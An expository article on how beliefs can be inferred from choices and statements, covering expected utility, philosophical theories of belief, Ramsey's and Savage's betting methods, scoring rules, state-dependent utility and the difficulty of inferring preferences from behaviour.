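# Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices and statements

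## How belief and preference together produce a choice

People constantly work out what others believe from what they do and say. Economists do the same with bets and market prices, psychologists with infants and animals, and artificial intelligence researchers now do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots. All of them rely on an old idea that an agent's beliefs and wants together produce its actions. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. The same idea applies to speech, since saying something is an action.

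Belief here means taking something to be the case, without the suggestion of faith or doubt that the everyday word can carry. People rarely think about most of their beliefs, such as the belief that they have heads. What someone believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that express the same proposition. On one common view, a proposition is the set of possible states of the world in which it is true, so believing that it rained last night means ruling out the states in which it didn't. This view makes the mathematics of choice easy, but it treats agents as if they believed everything that follows from their beliefs, an idealisation called logical omniscience.

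A degree of belief is a number from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open. An agent's belief state is everything it takes to be true or likely at a given time, usually modeled as a set of these numbers assigned to the possible states of the world. How degrees of belief relate to yes-or-no belief is unsettled. A person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery can be 0.9999 confident of losing and still regard the outcome as open, yet believe outright that their son is at school with less confidence than that.

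Unlike a belief, a preference is not mistaken just because it does not match the world, so someone can wish for sun while it rains without making an error. Decision theorists express how much an agent prefers an outcome as a number, its utility. Utility is not the same as money. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000. A rich man has good reason to buy it and a pauper does not, though both know the odds. Utility also does not imply selfishness, since someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners.

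### The pub and the bridge

Neither a belief nor a desire produces a particular behaviour by itself. In an example from the philosopher D. H. Mellor, someone who believes that a pub is open goes there only if they want a drink. A neighbour who has the same belief but isn't thirsty stays at home, and someone trying to give up drinking may take a longer way home because they believe the pub is open. Wanting a drink also doesn't lead to any particular action without some belief about where to get one.

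Expected utility theory puts the two ingredients into one formula. List the acts open to the agent and the states of the world that bear on how each act turns out. Then, for an act A,

EU(A) = P(s₁) × U(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × U(A, s₂) + …

where P(s) is the agent's degree of belief that state s obtains and U(A, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does A in that state. Expected utility is thus an average of how well the act might turn out, with the agent's own confidence as the weights. The theory recommends the act with the highest value.

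Suppose a traveller comes to a footbridge. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is safe and −90 if it is not, and taking the long path around is worth 0 either way. The traveller's degree of belief that the bridge is safe is p.

EU(cross) = 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

EU(go round) = 0

Crossing is the better choice only when 100p is more than 90, so p must be above 0.9. A traveller whose p is 0.95 gets an expected utility of 5 from crossing, and crosses. A traveller whose p is 0.8 would get −10, and goes round. The second traveller thinks the bridge is probably safe but makes the same choice as someone who is sure it will collapse.

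The threshold depends only on the utilities. If crossing a safe bridge is better than going round by G, and crossing an unsafe one is worse than going round by L, the traveller should cross when p, the probability that the bridge is safe, exceeds L / (G + L), here 90 / 100. Doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, does not change that fraction, so the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities still matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and must decide whether to take an umbrella. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unburdened, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking it is better, by 5 to 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it is better, by 4.4 to 4. The better choice changes even though the walker's belief about the weather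 and ranking of the three outcomes stay the same, so an observer who knew only the ranking could not predict what the walker would do.

In the bridge case, the planks are sound or rotten before the traveller arrives, and deciding to cross neither changes them nor tells the traveller anything about them. This assumption avoids a dispute among decision theorists about which probabilities belong in the formula when an act is itself evidence about the state of the world.

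A choice also depends on the agent's choice rule, which turns its beliefs and preferences into an act. Maximising expected utility is one such rule. An agent that always picks the act with the least bad worst case would refuse to cross the bridge whether it put the probability that the bridge will hold at 0.95 or 0.999. An agent that maximises expected utility with some random error would usually go round at 0.8 but occasionally cross. Expected utility theory wrongly predicts what people do in many real situations, though its defenders can still hold that it is right about how people ought to choose. For anyone inferring beliefs from acts, this means that an odd choice may come from an odd belief, preference or choice rule.

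### Belief as a map from preferences to acts

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other in his book *Inquiry* (1984), and Stanley explains and examines this account in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. On this account, a person believes a proposition when they are inclined towards acts that would serve their desires, "whatever they are", in a world where that proposition and their other beliefs were true. A person desires something when they are inclined towards acts that would help to bring it about in a world that matched their beliefs, whatever those happen to be.

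The phrase "whatever they are" leaves the preferences unspecified. For a given belief state, the choice rule turns each set of preferences into an act, and different preferences may lead to different acts. A belief state is therefore a map from preferences to acts, or at least fixes one. Here are small pieces of two such maps, for travellers who maximise expected utility with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95.

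| What the traveller cares about | Cross, safe | Cross, unsafe | Go round | Act at 0.8 | Act at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 10 | −90 | 0 | goes round | crosses |
| A fire is spreading along the long path | 10 | −90 | −50 | crosses | crosses |
| The traveller is carrying a child | 10 | −990 | 0 | goes round | goes round |
| A stunt diver hopes to fall in | −10 | 90 | 0 | crosses | goes round |

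The original case and the diver case distinguish the two belief states, while the fire and child cases do not. The diver case reverses the original result, since the less confident diver crosses precisely because the bridge might give way. Two belief states are the same only if they produce the same act under every possible set of preferences, but an observer normally sees an agent act under only one set or a few.

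Stalnaker's definition is about outright belief, and it fits awkwardly with a traveller who is 0.8 confident that the bridge is safe. If the bridge is safe, crossing would satisfy the traveller's desires, yet the traveller crosses when there is a fire and not on an ordinary day. Because the disposition to cross changes with the stakes, the definition gives no clear answer about whether the traveller believes the bridge is safe. Degrees of belief avoid this difficulty, since the traveller's confidence stays at 0.8 and, with the choice rule, determines the choice in every row of the table.

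The words about "other beliefs" matter too, as Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal illustrate in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*. They define "acting on" a proposition in terms of dominance. An agent acts on a proposition if it avoids any option that some alternative matches or beats in every state where the proposition is true, and beats outright in at least one. In their example, Chip believes that the security code of his bank card is 107, and a bank teller asks him for it. Surely he should answer "107", but the proposition about the code does not favour that answer on its own, because in some states where the code is 107, the teller is a thief and a false number would serve Chip better. Background about banks and tellers is also needed, so they propose including it in the information that Chip acts on. The same goes for the bridge, which might be safe but have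 a robber at the far end.

A deeper worry is that belief and desire are defined in terms of each other, so almost any belief can make sense of almost any act if the desires are strange enough. Stalnaker's second condition ties belief to the world. A state counts as the belief that the bridge is safe only if, under optimal conditions, the agent would be in that state only when the bridge is safe, and because it is. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in much the same way. Stanley describes the two conditions as a forward-looking aspect of the account, about what the belief leads to, and a backward-looking aspect, about what it indicates. Neither depends on the form in which the agent stores the information. Stalnaker holds that two agents could share a belief even if the insides of their heads had nothing in common.

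### Is the map the belief, or only its effect?

Philosophers disagree about that last claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the test case of Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His actual and potential behaviour is perfectly normal by human standards, but nobody knows what is inside him. The question is whether he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

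A dispositionalist will answer yes, because the pattern of dispositions *is* the belief. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, defends a version that includes dispositions to feel and to think as well as to act. In the example from *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), believing that there is beer in the fridge includes being apt to feel surprise at finding none. So on his view the map from preferences to acts is only part of the belief, and Rudolfo would need the rest of the pattern too. Including dispositions to feel and think helps with people who hide what they think. A Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong may never act on that belief, but condemns them in private thought. The map partly captures his belief too, since it covers what he would do if he no longer minded prison. But including feelings and thoughts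 means that belief no longer reduces to behaviour. Older dispositionalists hoped for such a reduction, and the standard objection was the one from the pub, that nobody can list the acts that go with a belief without mentioning desires and other beliefs. Schwitzgebel's kind of dispositionalist accepts this objection.

For interpretationists, whether an agent has a belief depends on whether attributing it makes good sense of what the agent does. To take what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance is to credit a system with beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on food. Described only as bodily movements, these have no evident connection, but they make sense together once an observer credits her with the belief that a hurricane may be coming. On Dennett's view, having that belief consists only in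 behaving in a pattern that the attribution captures. *True Believers* contrasts this with a realist picture, on which having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter about which observers make good or bad guesses. On the interpretationist picture, it is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. An interpretationist treats beliefs and preferences as two halves of one scheme, and Dennett accepts that two incompatible schemes may sometimes fit equally well. There may then be no fact about which scheme gives the agent's real beliefs.

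Representationalists think the map from preferences to acts is an effect of belief. To have a belief, they say, is to have an internal state that carries its content and plays the right role in inference, planning and speech. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then tells his daughter during a video about molluscs. On this view, something in his memory carried that content all along and caused the remark. Rudolfo's conduct is good evidence that he has states like this, but if he turned out to have none, he would have no beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that experiments can test the difference. Someone whose memory holds "there are eight planets", and nothing about 127, should judge that sentence true faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets", because the second takes an inference. A map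 from preferences to acts alone cannot account for the delay. Schwitzgebel replies that representationalism assumes more mental machinery than anyone has reason to believe in. A person could have stored countless near-equivalent things about the planets, and he asks which ones are really there and which of them drove a given act. He also thinks the view handles gradual change badly, as when someone slowly forgets a name over a lifetime. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that a stored representation can gradually become harder to reach, and that tests of recall and recognition can distinguish this from losing it.

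Stalnaker is hard to classify. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum list him among the dispositionalists, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts him among the philosophers who seem to combine a causal role for belief with internal representation. His two conditions explain the disagreement. The first is the map, and the second concerns how the agent's internal state responds to the world, which a list of preferences and acts leaves out.

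## Measuring belief through bets

An observer who knows what an agent wants can infer its beliefs from its choices. Bets are the simplest choices to work with because a bettor tries to profit from how the world is without changing it. If someone will pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if a footbridge is safe, they are apparently 80% confident that it is safe.

That conclusion holds only if every dollar matters equally to the bettor. Someone who dislikes risk might be 0.8 confident and still refuse to pay more than $70. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used bets to define probability in the 1930s, but Baccelli (2017) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that de Finetti's method could identify the beliefs only of people who value every dollar equally.

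### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already avoided this problem in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). He measured the agent's utilities first and used them to measure its beliefs. To start, he needed a single proposition that the agent believes to degree one half.

This proposition has to be ethically neutral, which means that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it is true. Suppose a traveller prefers a hot dinner to a cold sandwich, and a stranger has tossed a coin. The observer offers a choice between "dinner if heads, sandwich if tails" and "sandwich if heads, dinner if tails". If the traveller doesn't mind which bet they get, then, writing h for their degree of belief in heads,

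h × u(dinner) + (1 − h) × u(sandwich) = h × u(sandwich) + (1 − h) × u(dinner)

This rearranges to (2h − 1) × (u(dinner) − u(sandwich)) = 0. The traveller prefers the dinner, so the two utilities differ and h must be 0.5. If the traveller cared how the coin fell, a dinner after heads might be worth more or less than a dinner after tails, and then the terms would not cancel. The step also assumes that the degrees of belief in heads and in tails add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out.

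The observer can now use the coin to build a utility scale, which is an interval scale like Celsius. The observer sets the dinner at 100 and the sandwich at 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a bowl of soup for certain and the bet "dinner if heads, sandwich if tails", the soup is worth 50. Anything the traveller values the same as an even chance of soup or dinner is worth 75, and the observer can keep halving the gaps as long as there are suitable outcomes. More generally, if the traveller is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D.

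With utilities in hand, the observer can measure the traveller's degree of belief p in any other proposition. The traveller gets one outcome (the win) if the proposition is true and another (the loss) if it is false, and the observer looks for a sure option that the traveller values just as much as this bet. At that point

u(sure option) = p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(loss)

and so

p = (u(sure option) − u(loss)) / (u(win) − u(loss))

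Suppose a bet gives the traveller the dinner, worth 100, if the footbridge is safe and the sandwich, worth 0, if it is not. If the traveller is indifferent between this bet and a stew worth 80, then p = (80 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.8. Crossing the bridge can also serve as the bet. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is safe and −90 if it is not, so if the traveller is indifferent between crossing and taking a muddy path worth −10, then p = (−10 + 90) / (10 + 90) = 0.8 again.

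Measuring belief through bets works only for an agent who maximises expected utility. Ramsey's essay treated the resulting numbers as a psychological quantity, but a few years later, in his 1929 postscript *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete and offers a replacement that doesn't use ethically neutral propositions, a notion that philosophers have disputed.

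### Savage's method

The American statistician Leonard Savage started from belief instead, considering in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) choices between bets that have the same prize but pay out on different events. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if it snows seems to think rain more likely. How much they like money and how they feel about risk don't seem to matter, since the prize is $100 either way.

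Comparisons like this rank events by likelihood. A simple way to turn the ranking into numbers is to compare an event with draws from an urn. The traveller chooses between $100 if the bridge is safe and $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is black. If they prefer to bet on the bridge when 70 of the balls are black, prefer the urn when 90 are black, and are indifferent at 80, their choices imply a degree of belief of 0.8 that the bridge is safe. Savage assumed a set of states rich enough for the ranking alone to determine the numbers, so he did not need an urn with known odds.

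His theorem is about an agent who ranks acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. It assumes the following:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same result in some states, changing that shared result does not change which act the agent prefers.
- An outcome that the agent prefers to another overall is also preferable given any event that matters to the agent's choices.
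- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- The states divide so finely that altering an act in one small enough part of them never reverses a strict preference.

A further technical condition covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet all these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and a utility scale that is fixed apart from its zero and unit. However, the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, which these conditions don't guarantee.

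### Paying for accuracy

Experimenters often find it quicker to ask people for a number and pay them according to its accuracy. The most popular formula is the quadratic scoring rule, where the penalty is the square of the difference between the report and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Someone who reports r therefore loses (1 − r)² if the proposition is true and r² if it is false. The table shows the penalties for different reports by a traveller whose actual degree of belief that the bridge is safe is 0.8.

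| Report | Penalty if safe | Penalty if unsafe | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting honestly, whatever its degree of belief. If its degree of belief is p and it reports r, the expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The agent can change only the first term, which is zero when r = p. If the penalty were the distance from the truth rather than its square, the traveller would expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 by reporting 1, and so would do better to exaggerate.

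The quadratic rule still depends on how people value money. Suppose the payment is $10 minus $10 times the penalty, and the traveller's utility is the square root of the payment, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The traveller's best report is then about 0.74. Moving toward the middle gives up a little money if the bridge is safe, which is likely, but reduces the loss if it isn't. Experimenters had long noticed that people's reports cluster toward the middle, and came to suspect that risk aversion was the reason.

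A newer version, the binarized scoring rule, pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report that would have a penalty of 0.04 gives a 96% chance of winning, and one with a penalty of 0.64 gives a 36% chance. The only two results are winning and not winning, so attitudes to larger and smaller sums don't affect which report is best. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of the prize should report honestly. If the true probability is 0.8, an honest report wins 84% of the time, a report of 0.7 wins 83% and a report of 0.6 wins 80%.

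Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. They told undergraduates how many chances in ten there were that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, then asked how likely it was that the urn was red. The prize was $8. Since the students knew the probability, the experimenters knew what an honest answer would be.

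In *Belief Elicitation*, an earlier version of their study, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) told one group that honest reports gave the best chance of winning, and also showed them the exact chances for every possible answer. More than 40% of the group's reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The errors tended toward 50%. Students who got no numbers about the incentives made far fewer errors, with no systematic direction, so misunderstanding the question can't explain the result. Another group got the numbers gradually, as feedback after each round. They began about as accurate as the students without numbers and became as inaccurate as those who had the numbers from the start.

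The example suggests why. With a true probability of 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. The gain looks attractive to anyone who doesn't account for how unlikely a blue urn is, and the mistake lowers the overall chance of winning by just one percentage point. When people had a calculator that worked out this overall chance, their reports no longer leaned toward the centre, though many were still wrong. Danz and colleagues also dropped the question about belief and let people choose directly among the pairs of chances. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance.

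These errors can change a study's conclusions. When the same team repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women, and this difference helped explain why men entered more tournaments. Both findings disappeared when participants could see the incentive numbers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Other experiments have found that paying for accuracy still works better than not paying, so the problem seems to come more from showing people the numbers than from rewarding them.

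### One set of choices, two beliefs

A bettor who maximises expected utility without any error would avoid all these mistakes, and their bets could still mislead. In the bridge example, a doubtful traveller has a degree of belief of 0.8 that the bridge is safe and values crossing at 10 if it is and −90 if it isn't. Now take a confident traveller whose degree of belief is 0.95 and who values crossing at 8.42 and −360. Both of them value going round at 0. Crossing has an expected utility of −10 for the doubtful traveller, as before, and the confident one gets the same result:

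EU(cross) = 0.95 × 8.42 − 0.05 × 360 = 8 − 18 = −10

Both go round. The new utilities come from multiplying the old ones by the ratio of the old probability to the new, which is 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.842, if the bridge is safe, and 0.2 / 0.05, or 4, if it is unsafe. When every utility in each state changes in this way, and not only the utilities of crossing, the two travellers agree about every act A:

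0.95 × [0.842 × U(A, safe)] + 0.05 × [4 × U(A, unsafe)] = 0.8 × U(A, safe) + 0.2 × U(A, unsafe)

The probabilities cancel against the multipliers, so each act has the same expected utility for both travellers. They will make the same choice from any set of options, and an observer with a complete record of those choices couldn't tell which traveller was which. Tsakas (2025) gives the general rule in *Belief identification by proxy*. Let P be the agent's real probabilities and Q any others that also give every state some chance. Multiplying the utilities in each state s by P(s) / Q(s) makes Q account for the agent's choices exactly as well as P does.

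Savage's urn doesn't distinguish the doubtful traveller, who gives the bridge a 0.8 probability of being safe, from the confident one, who gives it 0.95. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to the doubtful traveller whether or not the bridge is safe. To the confident traveller it is worth 0.842 if the bridge is safe and 4 if it isn't, perhaps because they would then need money for a ferry. A bet that pays this prize if the bridge is safe is worth 0.95 × 0.842, or about 0.8, to the confident traveller. A bet that pays it if a ball drawn from an urn with 80 black balls in 100 is black is worth 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.842 + 0.05 × 4), which is also about 0.8. Both travellers are therefore indifferent between the two bets, and the method gives 0.8 for both.

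A quadratic scoring rule has the same weakness, even when the traveller is neutral about risk. Money is worth 4.75 times as much to the confident traveller if the bridge is unsafe, so they lower their reported probability that it is safe to reduce the penalty they would face in that state. Tsakas shows that such a person reports their real odds divided by this ratio. The confident traveller's odds of 19 to 1 that the bridge is safe become 4 to 1, and they report 0.8.

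Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that how much a prize is worth depends on the state of the world. If the two travellers had the same utilities, they would sometimes act differently, but an observer who sees only their choices does not know that their utilities differ.

Someone who wants only to predict more choices of the same kind can ignore the problem, since both descriptions predict the same choices. It matters to someone else at the bridge who has the original utilities, knows nothing about the planks and wants to rely on the traveller's judgement. That person would go round if the traveller's probability were 0.8 and cross if it were 0.95. An interpretationist might answer that there is no further fact about which number is right, but anyone who asks an expert for advice seems to assume that there is.

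### Mr Smith's four reactions

The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage, using an example that Baccelli develops into four cases. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Before she agrees to it, she wants to know what her husband, a surgeon who knows the procedure, thinks of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets. Mr Smith maximises expected utility, and if his wife lives, the utility of a sum of money to him equals the number of dollars. The cases differ in what money would be worth to him if she died.

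Suppose first that failure would make him cautious, so that the utility of a sum would be its square root, whereas if the operation succeeds it is the sum itself. He thinks success and failure equally likely. The decision theorist lets him bet either on failure or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of $100, the bet on the unlikely event has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on failure has one of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he bets on the unlikely event. With a prize of $9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on failure. Because his choice changes with the size of the prize, his bets do not rank events consistently by probability.

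He might instead become ascetic and see money as a burden, so that each dollar he receives has a utility of −1. Suppose he thinks the operation has a one-in-three chance of failing. A bet that pays $1 if it fails has an expected utility of −1/3, so he prefers a bet that can never pay, which has a utility of 0. His choices do give a consistent order here, but it ranks an impossible event as more likely than the operation failing.

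Suppose a man's wife is having an operation, and he would care about nothing, including money, if she died. He thinks the operation has a probability of one half of failing, but he won't give up a cent for a bet that pays if it fails. Under Savage's method, this indifference counts as certainty that the operation will succeed. Similarly, a political expert might be sure that a candidate she hates will win, but not care about any payoff she could collect if he did. Her bets could then imply that she is certain he will lose.

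Finally, a downhearted husband would carry on if the outcome were failure, but enjoy everything half as much. He too thinks success and failure equally likely. A $1 bet on success is worth 0.5 to him and a $1 bet on failure 0.25, so he bets exactly as someone with ordinary utilities would if they thought success twice as likely as failure, and Savage's method gives a probability of two thirds for success.

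The cautious and ascetic husbands violate Savage's conditions, so a careful observer who offers enough bets will see that something is wrong. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every condition, and the method gives a definite but false answer. Baccelli concludes that without an assumption about utilities, the bets support only the very weak claim that an agent must give an event a probability above zero if it makes any difference to the agent what they would get in that event.

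### Looking beyond choices

Savage replied by redescribing the outcomes. On his view, Mr Smith is betting for "$50 and my wife has died" or "$50 and my wife has lived" rather than simply for $50, and these outcomes can have different utilities. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem needs every outcome to be available in every state, so there would have to be an act that yields "$50 and my wife has lived" even in the states where she dies. Redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, though economists who study insurance have good uses for that concept. Baccelli argues that Ramsey's method doesn't avoid the problem either. If it describes outcomes so fully that none could occur in two states, the problem can't be stated in its terms, and otherwise the problem applies to it as well.

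Another approach, which the economist Jacques Drèze began in 1961, uses agents who can influence the event they are betting on. An archer who has bet on missing the target can miss on purpose, so a simple bet is an unreliable measure of his beliefs. But what he does to change the result also gives evidence of how much that result is worth to him. The approach doesn't work in Mr Smith's case, because he can't affect his wife's operation.

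Baccelli favours a solution from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. Besides ordinary bets, they ask the agent to rank hypothetical lotteries whose prizes include the state of the world, such as a 30% chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and a 70% chance of "$100 and the operation has failed". Because the lottery fixes the probabilities, Mr Smith's ranking reflects only his utilities, not his beliefs about the operation. In Baccelli's simplified example, which leaves out the value Mr Smith puts on his wife's life, the downhearted husband is indifferent between "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$100 and the operation has failed", so money is worth half as much to him after a failure. In his ordinary bets, he also values a prize on failure half as much as the same prize on success. His utilities fully explain that difference, so he must think the two results equally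 likely.

Like Ramsey, Karni and Schmeidler use known probabilities to measure utility before they measure belief. But some of the comparisons this requires are not choices anyone could make. To choose between his wife having certainly survived and having certainly died, Mr Smith would have to hold both beliefs at once, which is impossible in any circumstances, so he can only say which he prefers. Even these stated preferences don't reveal the devastated husband's degree of belief, because his utility after failure doesn't vary with money. They do show that he ignores bets on failure because he wouldn't care about the money, not because he thinks failure impossible.

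Baccelli argues that any complete solution for an agent who can't influence events must draw on more than choices. For the devastated and downhearted husbands, this follows because the rescaling produces rival descriptions that agree on every choice. His case is weaker for agents who violate Savage's conditions. He imagines someone whose utility for money is x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. He says he knows of no method that could recover this person's beliefs from choices alone, but he doesn't prove that none is possible. Baccelli later argues, in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), that some models of belief are more exposed to the problem than others, and that it can arguably be solved even for agents with no influence over events.

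### When utilities stay the same

The difficulty hardly arises for many bets. The students in Pittsburgh had no reason to want money more if the urn was red than if it was blue, so their incentives didn't need to be corrected for it. Tsakas thinks it is reasonable to assume state-independent utility if one is confident that the agent has no stake in which state obtains. Savage accepted the assumption more broadly, telling Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

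People often want to measure beliefs about matters in which the believer has a stake, and that stake can distort the bets. Party supporters, for example, rate their own candidate's chances more highly than their opponents do, which researchers usually attribute to wishful thinking. But a voter who would move to a more expensive country if their candidate lost has another reason to bet on that candidate, because money would buy more for them after a win. Some of the difference between the parties may therefore be measurement error. Professional investors may likewise hold assets that make money more valuable to them under some outcomes than under others.

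An observer can test the assumption up to a point. One test is to change the prize and see whether the order of the events changes, as it would for the cautious husband. Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank propose another in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*. The observer uses bets on one event to find the sum of money that lies halfway in utility between two others, then checks whether bets on a different event give the same sum. For the cautious husband, the sum halfway between $0 and $100 is $50 in bets on success but only $25 in bets on failure. For the downhearted husband it is $50 in both, so he passes the test. He would pass any test that uses only his bets, because they match those of a man with ordinary utilities who believes that success has a probability of two thirds. To find out what money would mean to him, the observer would have to ask him or know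 something about his marriage.

Tsakas offers a way to make the necessary assumption easier to defend. In his version of the story, a husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover. His wife's insurance choices would imply that she puts his chance of recovery at 0.9 if money were worth the same to her either way. He then enters a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. The observer asks the wife how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't, and pays her for accuracy on whichever question applies. Once his health is settled, she presumably doesn't care which pill he took, so an ordinary scoring rule should work for these questions.

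Suppose she answers 0.8 and 0.4. If her probability that he recovers is x, these answers must average out to the known chance that he got the drug, so 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5 and x = 0.25. That figure includes the benefit she hopes the drug will have. Her probability that he both recovers and got the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and her probability that he got the placebo is 0.5. Her degree of belief that he would recover without the drug is therefore 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Her insurance choices fit this only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

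The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a false assumption about utility could distort a measurement of belief. The method still needs assumptions that the wife's choices can't confirm. She must not care about the pill once she knows his health, she must accept that he had an even chance of getting the drug, and a placebo must leave her opinion of his chances the same as before the trial. Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces a doubtful assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another.

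## Inferring belief and desire together from behaviour

Bets and scoring rules work because an experimenter sets the prizes. Someone who watches a stranger turn back from a footbridge doesn't control the stakes, and doesn't know how safe the stranger thinks the bridge is, how much the stranger would mind falling in, or whether the stranger has thought about it sensibly.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the problem with a poker example that he credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice holds four tens and has one opponent left, Bob, who has just raised. She can only call or fold, and she can lose only if Bob has the two cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob is unlikely to have those cards, but he has played very confidently, so Alice might reasonably think either that she almost certainly has the better hand or that Bob probably does. She might want the money, or she might be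 attracted to Bob and want to lose as much as she can, hoping that a win will put him in a good mood.

| What Alice wants | She thinks her hand is better | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| The money | calls | folds |
| Bob to win | folds | calls |

If Alice calls, she either expects to win and wants to, or expects to lose and wants to. The call rules out two of the four combinations of belief and desire, but it doesn't settle what she believes or what she wants. Her earlier hands may not help, because if she wants Bob to savour his victory, she could play hard at first to make it worth more. Asking her may not help either, since people have good reasons to hide both their poker strategy and whom they are attracted to. Letting her raise as well might separate the four combinations, but the observer would then have more combinations to consider, because she could hold various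 beliefs about how Bob would respond to a raise.

### Rational, anti-rational or aimless

Every cell of the table assumes that Alice plays sensibly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption too. Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a reward function, which serves as the utility function, and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour. The planner includes the choice rule and any biases, and it would also have to include any false beliefs. They then assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.

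Even this observer can't work out the rewards, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. The doubtful traveller goes round because crossing has an expected utility of −10 and going round has one of 0. A second traveller, with every utility reversed, has an expected utility of +10 for crossing but also goes round, because this traveller always picks the worst option available. The two would behave identically in every other situation too, although the first wants to stay dry and the second wants to fall in.

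For any behaviour at all, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that fit it perfectly:

- A rational agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- An anti-rational agent has the opposite rewards, and always takes the lowest.
- An aimless agent has no goal, since every reward is 0, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

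When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the reward function and planner. Suppose someone has written a program for a sensible account of a person, with realistic goals and biases. A short routine can apply the planner to the rewards to work out what the person does, and another can turn that behaviour into any of the three odd explanations. None of them can therefore be much more complex than the simplest account that fits. Reversing a sensible account takes only two minus signs, so the account and its reverse are about equally simple.

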